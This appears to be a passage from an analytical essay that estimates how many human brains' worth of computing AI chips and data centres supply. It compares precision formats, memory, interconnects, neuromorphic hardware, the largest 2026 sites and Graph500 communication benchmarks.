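The TPU ran far below its peak on most of this work. It averaged 21.4 trillion operations per second, or 23 per cent of peak, with a range of 2.8 trillion to 86 trillion across the six networks. Using the central figure of 10^15 operations per second for one brain, the TPU was equivalent to 0.09 of a brain at peak speed and 0.02 at its average speed. Slow memory was the main cause of the shortfall. To stay fully busy, the TPU had to perform about 2,700 operations for every byte of weights it read, compared with about 590 for an H100. Jouppi and colleagues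 calculated that giving the TPU the K80's type of memory would roughly triple its speed.

They also calculated that a larger grid would have made the chip slightly slower. One of the networks used a matrix of 600 by 600 weights, which the 256-wide grid processes in nine pieces, taking 18 microseconds in total. A 512-wide grid needs only four pieces, but each takes four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds, and much of the grid is unused. Quadrupling the number of units would have quadrupled the chip's rating in brains, even though the chip would have done less work in the same time.

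Designers have since put much of their effort into memory. Google's TPU 8i, a 2026 chip for running models, has three times as much on-chip memory as the previous generation, according to Gupta and Mugazambi's *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (2026). Amazon's Trainium3SR, which went on sale in December 2026, has enough on-chip memory for a group of chips to hold an entire model without external memory, according to The Korea Times' *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference* (2026). Counts of operations barely reflect this work. Epoch AI found that in one year the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

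### One chip at four precisions

Nvidia added tensor cores, which are circuits for multiplying small matrices, to its GPUs, and the main AI chips are now more alike than their names suggest. The first production shipments of Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

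The table gives peak speeds in trillions of operations per second. The figures for Rubin come from Nvidia, those for Trainium from Amazon's cloud business AWS, and those for the B200 and B300 from Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator*. A dash marks a format with no listed speed.

| Chip | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First TPU (whole numbers) | – | 23 | 92 | – | 0.05 |
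| First Trainium | 48 | 191 | 191 | – | 0.10 |
| Trainium2 | 181 | 667 | 1,299 | – | 0.66 |
| H100 | 67 | 990 | 1,979 | – | 1 |
| Trainium3 | 183 | 671 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 1.3 |
| TPUv7 | – | – | About 4,600 | – | 2.3 |
| B200, as used in the GB200 | 80 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 |
| B300, as used in the GB300 | 80 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 2.5 |
| TPU 8t | – | – | About 6,300 | 12,600 | 3.2 |
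| Rubin | 130 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 8.8 |

The 8-bit figure for the TPU 8t, Google's 2026 training chip, is calculated as half its 4-bit speed, because Gupta and Mugazambi say that 4-bit numbers double the output of its matrix unit. For Rubin at 4 bits, the table uses Nvidia's figure for training rather than the 50,000 Nvidia lists for inference.

At 30 per cent utilisation and 10^15 operations per second per brain, one Rubin chip converts as follows:

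> 32-bit: 0.04 of a brain
>
> 16-bit: 1.2 brains
>
> 8-bit: 5.3 brains
>
> 4-bit: 10.5 brains

The highest of these counts is about 270 times the lowest. A factor of roughly 15 comes from the matrix circuits, which handle a shortened version of 32-bit numbers, called TF32, at 2,000 trillion operations per second. They can't multiply ordinary 32-bit numbers. The remaining factor of 17.5 comes from using numbers with fewer bits.

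The same split applies to growth over time. A developer who trained models at 16 bits on H100s in 2022 and trains them at 4 bits on Rubin chips today gets 35 times as many operations per chip, but Rubin is only four times as fast as the H100 at 16 bits. The rest of the gain comes from lower precision. Google's chips are easier to compare over time because they started at 8 bits. From the first TPU to the TPU 8t, 8-bit speed rose 68-fold in 11 years, or about 47 per cent a year.

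Epoch AI bases its H100e ratings on 8-bit speed because the main laboratories now use 8-bit numbers for both training and inference. It considers the choice unimportant in most cases, since halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed. That holds for the H100 and the B200 but not for some newer designs. Rubin is 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Trainium3 is twice as fast as Trainium2 at 8 bits but almost the same speed at 16.

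As Rubin chips replace older ones, the world total in H100e will therefore rise faster than it would on a 16-bit count. A million Rubin chips will add 8.8 million H100e, or about 5 million brains, although at 16 bits they match only 4 million H100s. Early results suggest that the 8-bit rating is too high. Goldstuck reports in *AWS re:Invent* that Amazon's new Rubin servers train models nearly twice as fast as its GB300 servers and run them two and a half times as fast. Rubin's 8-bit peak is 3.5 times the B300's, so if the two servers hold the same number of chips, the H100e rating overstates the improvement by 40 to 75 per cent.

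Even "8-bit" is ambiguous, because it can refer to floating-point numbers or whole numbers. The B300 performs 5,000 trillion 8-bit floating-point operations per second, but only 330 trillion on 8-bit whole numbers, the kind that the first TPU used. On whole numbers it would rate as a sixth of an H100.

Amazon says that Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027, will have ten times Trainium3's 4-bit speed, which would be about 25,000 trillion operations per second. But Trainium3 runs no faster at 4 bits than at 8. If Trainium4 is twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8, as is usual, its 8-bit speed will be only five times Trainium3's, or about 6.4 H100e.

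### Speed, price and energy

Speed per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that raw operations per second had risen only about 20 per cent a year, and that tensor cores and smaller number formats supplied the rest. Over ten years, growth of 20 per cent a year multiplies speed by about 6, and growth of 60 per cent multiplies it by about 110. Epoch AI thinks that designers had taken most of the easy gains from lowering precision by 2025, because 4-bit numbers leave little or no room to shrink further. Future growth will have to come from elsewhere, such as denser transistors or more silicon in each package.

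Performance per dollar has recently improved at a similar pace. Epoch AI found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 per cent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. It measured performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits, so doubling a chip's speed by halving its precision does not count as an improvement. Performance per dollar rose only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. Since the early 2010s, it has doubled about every two and a half years.

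By this measure, a dollar spent on the GB300 in late 2025 bought 2.3 times as much performance as one spent on the H100. The ratio was 4.4 for Amazon's Trainium2 and 5.9 for Google's TPU v6e, but those figures use what Amazon and Google pay their manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's large profit margin. An outside customer would pay more for a TPU.

At these prices, one brain's worth of computing at 8 bits and 30 per cent utilisation costs about $44,000 on H100s, $29,000 on GB300s and $7,500 on TPU v6e chips at Google's cost. The same amount of computing costs $11,000 on the RTX 5070 Ti gaming card. Data-centre buyers pay Nvidia several times more per operation than gamers do because they also need large, fast memories and fast links between chips.

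Chip rental prices have not fallen for laboratories this year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that customers renewing long rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. Observer reported that rents for the B300 had risen by more than 60 per cent since its introduction. A brain-equivalent can therefore become more expensive to use even as it becomes cheaper to manufacture.

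Energy efficiency has improved more slowly than speed per chip, so each generation tends to draw more power. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that efficiency doubled every two years. Epoch AI's current overview also gives 40 per cent, but with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean 29 per cent a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found growth of 34 per cent a year for whole systems, so the true rate is probably between 30 and 40 per cent.

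Epoch AI estimates that an installed H100 needs 1,453 watts of power capacity, including its share of the server and other equipment, and a GB200 chip 2,090 watts. Each brain-equivalent therefore needs about 2,400 watts on H100s or 1,400 on GB200s, compared with 20 watts for a real brain. If efficiency improved by 35 per cent a year, chips would match the brain's efficiency about 14 years after the GB200. On the low figure of 10^13 operations per second for the brain, they already match it.

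### How precise is a synapse?

The case for counting 8-bit or 4-bit operations depends partly on how finely the brain sets the strength of its synapses. The best-known measurement is in *Nanoconnectomic Upper Bound on the Variability of Synaptic Plasticity*, by Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), who used electron microscope images to reconstruct a tiny block of a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory. They looked for pairs of synapses that one nerve fibre had made on the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair have received the same signals, so any difference in their size indicates how imprecisely the cell sets that size.

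The paired synapses differed in size by only about 8 per cent, while the largest synapses in the block had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues calculated that this range has room for at least 26 distinguishable sizes:

> log2(26) = 4.7 bits per synapse

The result rests on a small number of synapse pairs from one region of a rat's brain, and it assumes that a synapse's size reliably indicates its strength. Taken at face value, a synapse's 26 possible sizes fall between the 16 values of a plain 4-bit number and the 256 values of an 8-bit number. Nvidia's 4-bit format comes closer to a synapse than a plain 4-bit number does, because it adds an 8-bit scale factor to every block of 16 numbers and so uses 4.5 bits for each.

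Besides storing synaptic strengths, a neuron combines signals from thousands of synapses, and the sum needs more precision than any single signal. The first TPU multiplied 8-bit numbers but added up the products in 32 bits, so its "8-bit operations" were only partly 8-bit. Learning may also need finer steps than 26 synapse sizes allow. When Jouppi and colleagues wrote in 2017, 8-bit whole numbers were usually good enough for running a trained network, but nearly all training still used floating point.

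On the other hand, real synapses are noisy, and a spike often arrives without releasing any transmitter. Exact 8-bit arithmetic may well be more precise than the brain needs, but it seems a fair match for a synaptic event. Using 4 bits is defensible for storing a synapse's strength but doubtful for calculations involving it.

Manufacturers also count operations differently from Carlsmith, whose low figure allows one addition per spike. A matrix unit performs a multiplication and an addition, which the manufacturer counts as two operations. If each spike required one multiply-add, an H100 would equal about 30 brains at the low figure instead of 60. This would matter less at the central figure, which already allows ten operations per spike at a synapse, based on the midpoints of Carlsmith's ranges.

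### Sparse brains and dense chips

Precision matters less than how each kind of hardware handles inactive inputs. At Carlsmith's firing rates, only one synapse in 1,000 to 10,000 receives a spike in any given millisecond, and the brain does little at the rest. A systolic array multiplies every entry in its grid, including the zeros. Jouppi and colleagues left out support for sparse matrices to get the first TPU finished. Nvidia's chips can skip two of every four values, but matching the brain would mean skipping at least 999 of every 1,000.

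A program that performed a multiply-add at each of 10^14 synapses every millisecond would need about 340 H100s at 30 per cent utilisation, compared with 1.7 on the central figure. Anyone who uses the central figure to convert a number of accelerators into a number of brains therefore assumes that software can rearrange the brain's scattered work into dense blocks.

Language models provide some support for that assumption. Many recent ones are mixtures of experts, which divide many of their parameters into blocks and use only a few of the blocks for each token. Accelerators can exploit this coarse form of sparsity because each block in use is a dense matrix. Nobody knows whether all of the brain's abilities can be achieved with this kind of sparsity, and the objection remains strong for anyone who wants to simulate a brain rather than just match its performance.

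### Neuromorphic chips

Some engineers have built the sparsity into the hardware instead. A neuromorphic chip has many small cores, each of which stores the strengths of its own synapses and stays idle until a spike arrives. The core then updates only the neurons that the spike affects, and if one of them fires, it sends a short message to the other cores. Engineers call this event-driven operation.

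Intel's Hala Point, delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. It has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts. SpiNNaker2, designed in Dresden and Manchester, has 152 small Arm processors on each chip. The machine in Dresden has about 5 million of these processors, enough for at least 5 billion simple neurons, or 5 per cent of a brain. In August 2025 Zhejiang University presented Darwin Monkey, which has more than 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses and draws about 2,000 watts.

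By Intel's figures, Hala Point can process 380 trillion synaptic events a second. That exceeds the midpoint of Carlsmith's range for a whole brain, about 10^14, although the machine can store only about a thousandth of a brain's synapses. Dividing its maximum power by that rate gives about 7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per event. An H100 at its rated 8-bit speed uses about 0.7 picojoules per multiply-add. The comparison is rough because it compares a whole machine with a chip alone, but it suggests that event-driven hardware saves energy only if fewer than about one synapse in ten is active at each step. A simulated brain would easily meet that condition, but today's language models mostly don't, because each matrix they use is dense.

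In a 2021 review of work on the original Loihi, Mike Davies and colleagues at Intel reported that conventional feed-forward networks gained little or nothing from the chip, while networks with sparse activity and precisely timed spikes performed some computations with a small fraction of the usual energy and delay. Steven Abreu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model to Loihi 2 by removing its matrix multiplications. In preliminary results, it had up to three times the throughput of ordinary language models on a small Nvidia GPU and used half the energy. The model had 370 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

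Neuromorphic machines add almost nothing to the computing available for AI research. Intel rates Hala Point at up to 20 × 10^15 operations per second on conventional networks, the same as ten H100s, or about six brains at 30 per cent utilisation. This rating is generous, because Intel's test used a network with nine-tenths of its connections removed and counted the operations the machine skipped. A thousand Hala Points would add 10,000 H100e to the 20 million that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. Researchers can run their existing models on new GPUs, but they would have to redesign their models and training methods for neuromorphic machines, much as Moravec had to rearrange his mapping program for the Connection Machine.

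## From TPU pods to Colossus: when many chips can work as one machine

AI laboratories get nearly all their computing from ordinary accelerators, which they link in very large numbers. At the end of November 2026, the largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had about 1.5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. At 30 per cent utilisation, that is equivalent to 880,000 brains, using the central figure of 10^15 operations per second per brain.

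Running 880,000 separate brain-equivalents takes little networking. Training or running a single system with all that power takes a great deal.

Copies of a language model can work independently when they serve users, but not during training. A model with a trillion 8-bit parameters takes up a terabyte, which just fits in the memory of four Nvidia B300 chips. When serving users, each copy exchanges a few hundred bytes of text a second with each user and nothing with the other copies, so the copies could be in different countries. During training, the copies have to combine what they have learned after every step, so one slow link can hold up every chip.

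*AI+HW 2035* (2026), a roadmap for AI hardware, warns that delay, bandwidth and coordination between chips become the main constraints as models are spread over more chips. Moravec ran into the same problem in 1992, when slow links wasted most of the Connection Machine's power.

### Four distances

Data moves more slowly the further it has to go. The table gives Nvidia's specifications for three generations of its chips. The link speeds are for one direction, which is half the figure Nvidia usually advertises for links within a rack.

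| | H100 (2022) | B300 (2025) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip to its own memory | 3,350 GB/s | 8,000 GB/s | 22,000 GB/s |
| Chip to others in its linked group | 450 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |
| Chip to the building's network | 50 GB/s | 100 GB/s | 200 GB/s |
| Usual size of a linked group | 8 chips | 72 chips | 72 chips |
| Memory per chip | 80 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |

An H100 can read its own memory 67 times as fast as it can send data across the building. Within a linked group, switches connect every chip to every other, and programmers can treat the group almost as one very large chip. A rack of 72 Rubin chips has about as much computing power as 380 brains, using the central figure.

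Google links more chips together, but more loosely. A pod of its TPUv7 has up to 9,216 chips in a three-dimensional grid, and each chip connects directly to six neighbours. A chip's six links together carry about 600 GB/s in each direction. A full pod is equivalent to about 21,000 H100e, or 12,600 brains. Data for a distant chip has to pass through the chips in between, so a pod works best on programs that send most of their data between neighbours.

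The building's network joins racks or pods through further layers of switches. It can connect hundreds of thousands of chips, but at a ninth of the speed of the links inside a rack.

Light in the optical fibre between sites covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, while even a fast nerve fibre carries a signal only about 10 centimetres in that time. But a language model works through its layers in order, so delays between sites add up. If two sites 100 kilometres apart shared the work of every layer, and the model had 100 layers that each exchanged data twice, the signal's travel time alone would add a tenth of a second to every token. Operators therefore have good reason to keep each running copy of a model inside one rack or pod.

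### The largest sites

Epoch AI estimates that Project Rainier, the campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e. Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older site in Memphis, had 230,000 Nvidia chips at the time, which come to 276,000 H100e. The table compares them with the five largest sites of late 2026:

| Site | Date | H100e | Brains (10^15, 30 per cent utilisation) |
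|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | End of 2025 | 276,000 | 160,000 |
| Project Rainier, New Carlisle | End of 2025 | 470,000 | 280,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | November 2026 | 769,000 | 460,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | November 2026 | 770,000 | 460,000 |
| Project Rainier, New Carlisle | November 2026 | 818,000 | 490,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | November 2026 | 1,019,000 | 600,000 |
| Colossus 2 | November 2026 | 1,475,000 | 880,000 |

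Colossus 2 has the computing power of 88 million brains on the low estimate of 10^13 operations per second per brain, and of 8,800 on the high estimate of 10^17. The five largest sites together have 4.9 million H100e, about 12 per cent of what will probably be running worldwide at the end of the year.

Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in 2024, slightly faster than the world total has grown. Colossus 2 had a capacity of 278,000 H100e in October 2025, 556,000 in April 2026 and 1.1 million in June, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which projects 1.8 million for early 2027.

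According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), an estimate of a site's power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, so the order of the middle three sites in the table means little. The ranking also depends on whether sites are compared by power or by computation. New Carlisle draws about a quarter more power than Abilene but does less computation, because its Trainium2 chips are less efficient than Abilene's newer Nvidia chips.

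The chips at one site also may not work as one machine. Epoch AI counts buildings within about 10 kilometres of each other as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them, and an operator may divide a site among many jobs. Several companies share Colossus 2. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, but the largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for a model it never released, used 32,000. On the central figure, those 32,000 chips come to 19,000 brains, a small fraction of what Meta had.

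Large runs have still grown quickly. In 2023 Google demonstrated that it could train language models on 50,944 TPUv5e chips at once, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The TPUv5e is a small chip, and the whole system had about the peak speed of 10,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected in November 2025 that the largest run two years later could use 2.5 million H100e if the trend held. No single site has that many yet. Epoch AI's construction timelines suggest that perhaps one will by the end of 2027, so a run of that size by then would need either an entire new site or several older ones working together.

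Google already builds for the second option. *Data Centers 2026*, by datacenterrichness, describes Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus, Ohio, each of which spans several campuses. Epoch AI estimates that Google's sites in Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs had a combined 380,000 or so H100e by mid-2026. Together they exceed Colossus 1, though each is smaller.

### One training run on a million chips

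Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^12 parameters on H100s. One chip can't hold the model, so the developer splits each copy over 64 chips and runs many copies in parallel, each on different text. In each step, every copy computes a gradient, which gives a small correction to each parameter. The chips then average the gradients across copies so that every copy starts the next step with the same parameters.

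Each chip has to average its own 64th of the model. The usual method makes it send about twice that amount of data, once to add up the gradients and once to distribute the result:

> parameters per chip = 10^12 ÷ 64 = 1.56 × 10^10
>
> gradients at 2 bytes each = 31 GB
>
> data sent per step = 2 × 31 GB = 62 GB
>
> time at 50 GB/s = 1.25 seconds

Remarkably, this time hardly depends on how many copies there are. The time for computing does. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to run the model and four to work out the gradients. If the developer uses 60 million tokens per step and each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second:

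> operations per step = 6 × 10^12 × 6 × 10^7 = 3.6 × 10^20
>
> time on 100,000 chips = 3.6 × 10^20 ÷ (10^5 × 4 × 10^14) = 9 seconds
>
> time on 1,000,000 chips = 0.9 seconds

With 100,000 chips, communication adds about 14 per cent to the computing time of each step. With a million, communication takes longer than computing. If the chips finish computing before they communicate, a step takes 10.25 seconds on the smaller cluster and 2.15 seconds on the larger one, so ten times the hardware gives less than five times the speed. The smaller cluster does the work of 35,000 brains and the larger one the work of 170,000, but the larger one would do the work of 400,000 if its chips never had to wait.

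Developers can overlap the two kinds of work by sending the gradients for the last layers while the chips are still computing those for earlier ones. With perfect overlap, a step takes as long as the slower of the two, which is 9 seconds on the smaller cluster and 1.25 seconds on the larger. Ten times as many chips then make each step about seven times faster.

They can also use more text per step. With 600 million tokens per step, a million chips again compute for 9 seconds, and communication adds little to that time. But a bigger batch only makes the average gradient more accurate, and beyond some point more text barely helps. A run of 15 trillion tokens would make 250,000 corrections to the model at the smaller batch size and only 25,000 at the larger. Nobody can tell from the hardware alone how much less the model would learn with fewer corrections.

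The example assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token, but many recent models don't. If a mixture-of-experts model uses a tenth of its parameters for each token, the computing time on 100,000 chips falls to 0.9 seconds. But nearly every parameter gets a gradient over a whole batch, so exchanging gradients still takes 1.25 seconds. Such a model therefore reaches the communication limit with a tenth as many chips.

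Newer hardware has the same problem. Rubin is four times as fast as the H100 at 16-bit arithmetic and has four times the network bandwidth, so the ratio in the example stays the same. If the developer trains at 8 bits instead, Rubin's arithmetic is nearly 18 times as fast as the H100's at 16 bits, and the network falls behind unless the developer also shrinks the gradient data it sends.

Splitting the run between two sites is easier than it sounds. Each site first adds up the gradients from its own copies, so only one full set, about 2 terabytes, has to cross in each direction per step:

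> 2 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 10 seconds = 200 GB/s = 1.6 terabits per second

A single pair of optical fibres can carry tens of terabits per second, and a few milliseconds of delay make little difference to a training step that lasts for seconds. Distance therefore matters much less for training many copies than for running one copy, as long as each copy stays within its own building.

### What large runs achieve

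The example's rate of 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip is what Meta reported for Llama 3, which it trained on up to 16,384 H100s in 2024. That was 41 per cent of the chips' 16-bit peak, compared with 43 per cent on half as many chips. The batch size was the same, so each copy of the model had half as much text to work on in the larger run. Doubling the chips made training about 1.9 times as fast.

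DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens, 37 billion parameters in use per token and 2.66 million chip-hours. From these figures:

> operations = 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 = 3.3 × 10^24
>
> per chip = 3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (2.66 × 10^6 × 3,600 seconds) = 3.4 × 10^14 per second

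This is 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak. Measured against that peak, the Llama 3 figure also falls, to 20 per cent. The H100e is an 8-bit unit, so a working figure of 30 per cent is probably too high for training runs like these two. At 20 per cent, Colossus 2 would be worth 580,000 brains instead of 880,000. Software has improved in the two years since both runs, so utilisation may now be higher, but the leading American laboratories seldom publish theirs.

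Power consumption is a poor proxy for how much computing a site does. Epoch AI reports that AI data centres typically draw 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity, with idle time and maintenance accounting for the rest. A chip waiting for data still draws power, so a site can draw 80 per cent of its power capacity while performing 20 per cent of its rated arithmetic.

Failures also become more frequent as clusters grow. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, or about one every three hours, but still kept the run going more than 90 per cent of the time. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would be interrupted every half hour, and a run across all of Colossus 2, which has nearly 600,000 chips, would be interrupted about every five minutes. Developers cope by saving their progress often and replacing failed chips without restarting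 the whole job. Silent errors, where a chip returns a wrong answer without warning, are harder to handle, and *AI+HW 2035* suggests that reliability could be off by as much as a hundredfold if engineers handle such problems badly.

### A brain's memory takes 1,250 chips

Arithmetic is the easiest part of a brain to match, since two H100s supply enough of it on the central figure. Storing the brain's connections takes far more hardware. If each of 10^14 synapses needs one byte:

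> 10^14 bytes ÷ 80 GB per chip = 1,250 H100s

The estimate is as rough as the synapse count. Memory would require 12,500 chips with 10^15 synapses, or about 730 with the 4.7 bits per synapse that Bartol and colleagues inferred. In every case, memory requires hundreds of times more chips than arithmetic does.

Counting brains by memory therefore gives a much lower number. Colossus 2 can do enough arithmetic for 880,000 brains, but if nearly all its chips are B300s, its memory can hold the synapses of only about 1,600 separate brains.

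Newer chips have widened the gap between the memory and the arithmetic a brain would need. Storing a brain's synapses would take about 350 Rubin chips, but a fifth of one chip would supply the arithmetic. The ratio of chips needed for memory to chips needed for arithmetic has risen from about 740 with the H100 to more than 1,800 with Rubin.

Moravec checked his estimate using the old ratio of one byte of memory for each instruction per second. AI accelerators now have far less memory relative to their speed. An H100 has one byte for every 25,000 operations per second.

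Slower storage such as flash drives could hold 100 terabytes cheaply, but it doesn't solve the problem, because a program that uses every synapse several times a second would have to read hundreds of terabytes a second from it. Even with their fast memory, the 1,250 chips could go through the full set of synapses at most about 42 times a second, because each H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes.

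### Copies that share their weights

The best answer to the memory problem is to run many copies of the same brain at once. The 1,250 chips that store one set of synapses can do the arithmetic for about 740 brains. If an operator runs 740 copies together, each weight that a chip reads from memory is used for all of them, and the average copy takes up fewer than two chips. Companies already run language models this way. On this view, the brain count based on arithmetic is right as long as the operator wants hundreds of copies rather than one.

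Sharing has limits, though, because each copy needs its own memory to store the current state of its neurons, just as a language model needs memory for each conversation. If that takes four bytes for each of 10^11 neurons, each copy needs 400 GB, the memory of five H100s. Sharing then reduces the number of chips needed per brain from 1,250 to a little over five, rather than to two.

Learning is a more serious problem. A copy that changes its synapses as it gains experience no longer has the same weights as the others. If every copy learns separately, they can't share one set of weights, and each needs its own 100 terabytes. As a compromise, each copy could store only the synapses that differ from the common set. The table shows how many brains 10,000 H100s, with 800 terabytes of memory in total, could run in each case.

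| What each copy stores for itself | Memory per copy | Brains on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (arithmetic is the only limit) | None | 5,900 |
| The state of its neurons | 0.4 TB | 1,750 |
| The state of its neurons and 1 per cent of its synapses | 1.4 TB | 500 |
| The state of its neurons and all its synapses | 100.4 TB | 7 |

The third row is optimistic because it leaves out the space needed to record which synapses have changed. Nobody knows what share of a person's synapses change in a way that matters over a day or a year, so it is hard to say which row would best describe human-like workers who learn on the job.

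Copies could also pool what they learn by averaging their changes into one shared set of weights, as in the training example. This keeps memory use low but gives every copy the same knowledge. It also brings back the network traffic, because a model with 100 trillion weights has a hundred times as many gradients to exchange as the one in the example.

The sharing argument mostly holds for today's AI agents, because their weights stay fixed while they work and they keep what they learn in their working text or in files. It would hold less well for a population of AI researchers that each built up expertise in their own weights over months.

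### Arithmetic has outrun memory

The imbalance between arithmetic and memory has built up over decades. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, fitted trends to 20 years of server hardware:

| | Growth every two years | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic speed | 3.0 times | 60,000 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 times | 100 times |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1.4 times | 30 times |

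Memory capacity has also lagged behind processing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's 2004 Earth Simulator with El Capitan, a 2024 American supercomputer. El Capitan is about 42,400 times as fast but has only 540 times as much memory. They conclude that memory and the links between chips, not processing power, are now the main hardware obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain.

William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1995. Suppose a processor finds 80 per cent of the data it needs in a small store on the chip and fetches the other 20 per cent from main memory. If each fetch takes more than five clock ticks, the average wait per piece of data is longer than a one-tick calculation, and a faster processor doesn't speed up the work.

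Gholami and colleagues showed the effect with two older language models of about the same size, BERT-Base and GPT-2. The two perform about the same number of operations on a text of a given length, but GPT-2 took far longer on an Intel processor handling a single text. BERT processes all the words together, so it uses each parameter it reads from memory for the whole text. GPT-2 writes one token at a time and has to read its parameters again for each one.

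Part of the gain in arithmetic came from using fewer bits per number. Shorter numbers also mean fewer bytes to send over each link, so the gap is narrower when measured in numbers moved instead of bytes.

Designers have also responded since by speeding up memory and links. Over the four years between the H100 and Rubin, the old trends would have multiplied arithmetic speed by 9, memory bandwidth by 2.6 and link speed by 2. Nvidia's 8-bit arithmetic speed grew 8.8-fold, almost exactly on trend, but memory bandwidth grew 6.6-fold and link speed 4-fold. At 16 bits, arithmetic speed grew only 4-fold, so for developers who keep to 16-bit numbers, memory bandwidth has grown more than arithmetic speed.

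These gains are in bandwidth, however. Memory capacity per chip rose only 3.6 times over the same period and didn't rise at all between the B300 and Rubin. One way to save memory in training is to discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed, which Gholami and colleagues say can cut the memory for those results to a fifth with 20 per cent more computing. But the weights of a brain-sized system can't be recalculated this way and have to be stored somewhere.

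### Counting brains by traversed edges

AI Impacts proposed comparing brains and computers by communication alone. It chose the Graph500 test, which measures how fast a machine can explore a large random network. The machine starts at one point, follows every link to its neighbours, then every link from those, until it has reached the whole network. It repeats this from 64 random starting points. The score is in TEPS, the number of links followed per second. The machine spends nearly all its time fetching scattered data from memory and from other chips, so the speed of its arithmetic hardly affects the score.

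No brain can take the test, so AI Impacts counted how often signals cross synapses:

> synapses × average spikes per second = TEPS
>
> low: 1.8 × 10^14 × 0.1 = 0.18 × 10^14
>
> high: 3.2 × 10^14 × 2 = 6.4 × 10^14

The calculation is close to Carlsmith's count of spikes at synapses. Its main advantage is that it doesn't require a guess about how much computing each spike involves, but it assumes that following a link in a computer is equivalent to a spike crossing a synapse. A spike might carry more information through its exact timing, though one of the researchers expected this to make less than a twofold difference. The estimate also leaves out all communication inside neurons and assumes that neurons that fire more often have no more synapses than those that fire less.

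The two networks also have different shapes. The largest Graph500 networks of the time had 2 × 10^12 points with about 32 links each, while the brain has 10^11 neurons with several thousand links each. AI Impacts thought the difference would matter little, because the time to explore a network depends mostly on the total number of links. It also suspected that the brain's network would be easier to handle than a random one, since many of its links are short.

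In 2014 the American supercomputer Sequoia held the record at 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, just inside the bottom of the range for a brain. In June 2025 Japan's Fugaku led the list for the eleventh time in a row with 2.04 × 10^14 TEPS, according to Electronics Media's *Supercomputer Fugaku retains first place worldwide in Graph500 rankings* (2025). That November, Nvidia reported 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS on a cluster of 8,192 H100s, twice Fugaku's score.

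Measured by arithmetic speed, those 8,192 H100s equal about 4,900 brains on the central figure. Measured by TEPS, they equal between 0.6 and 23. The two results differ by a factor of 200 to 7,600.

The lower count matters more to anyone who wants to copy the brain's wiring, because such a program would have to follow scattered links. AI Impacts describes its figure as a minimum for a simulation that includes connections and firing. Language models use dense matrices, so they avoid the problem almost entirely. If such models can do whatever a brain does, the TEPS count is a poor guide to how much human-level work a cluster can support.

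Small networks give far better scores per watt. Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), a ranking by energy efficiency, lists a single Chinese machine that reached 1.8 × 10^12 TEPS while drawing 83 watts. Ten of these machines, drawing 830 watts together, would match the low estimate for a brain. But the test network had only about a billion links, a hundred-thousandth as many as the brain has, so it fit in one machine's memory.

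AI Impacts also forecast the price of matching a brain. In 2015 it was $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, at about $0.26 an hour for each billion TEPS. AI Impacts expected TEPS per dollar to grow tenfold every four years, which would bring the price below $100 an hour between 2022 and 2029. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, Nvidia's record cluster costs about $16,000 an hour, and matching a brain costs roughly $700 to $26,000. The price has fallen about sixfold in ten years, while the forecast implied a fall of more than three hundredfold. The record-holder may not be the cheapest machine for the job, but communication on this scale has become cheaper far more slowly than AI Impacts expected.

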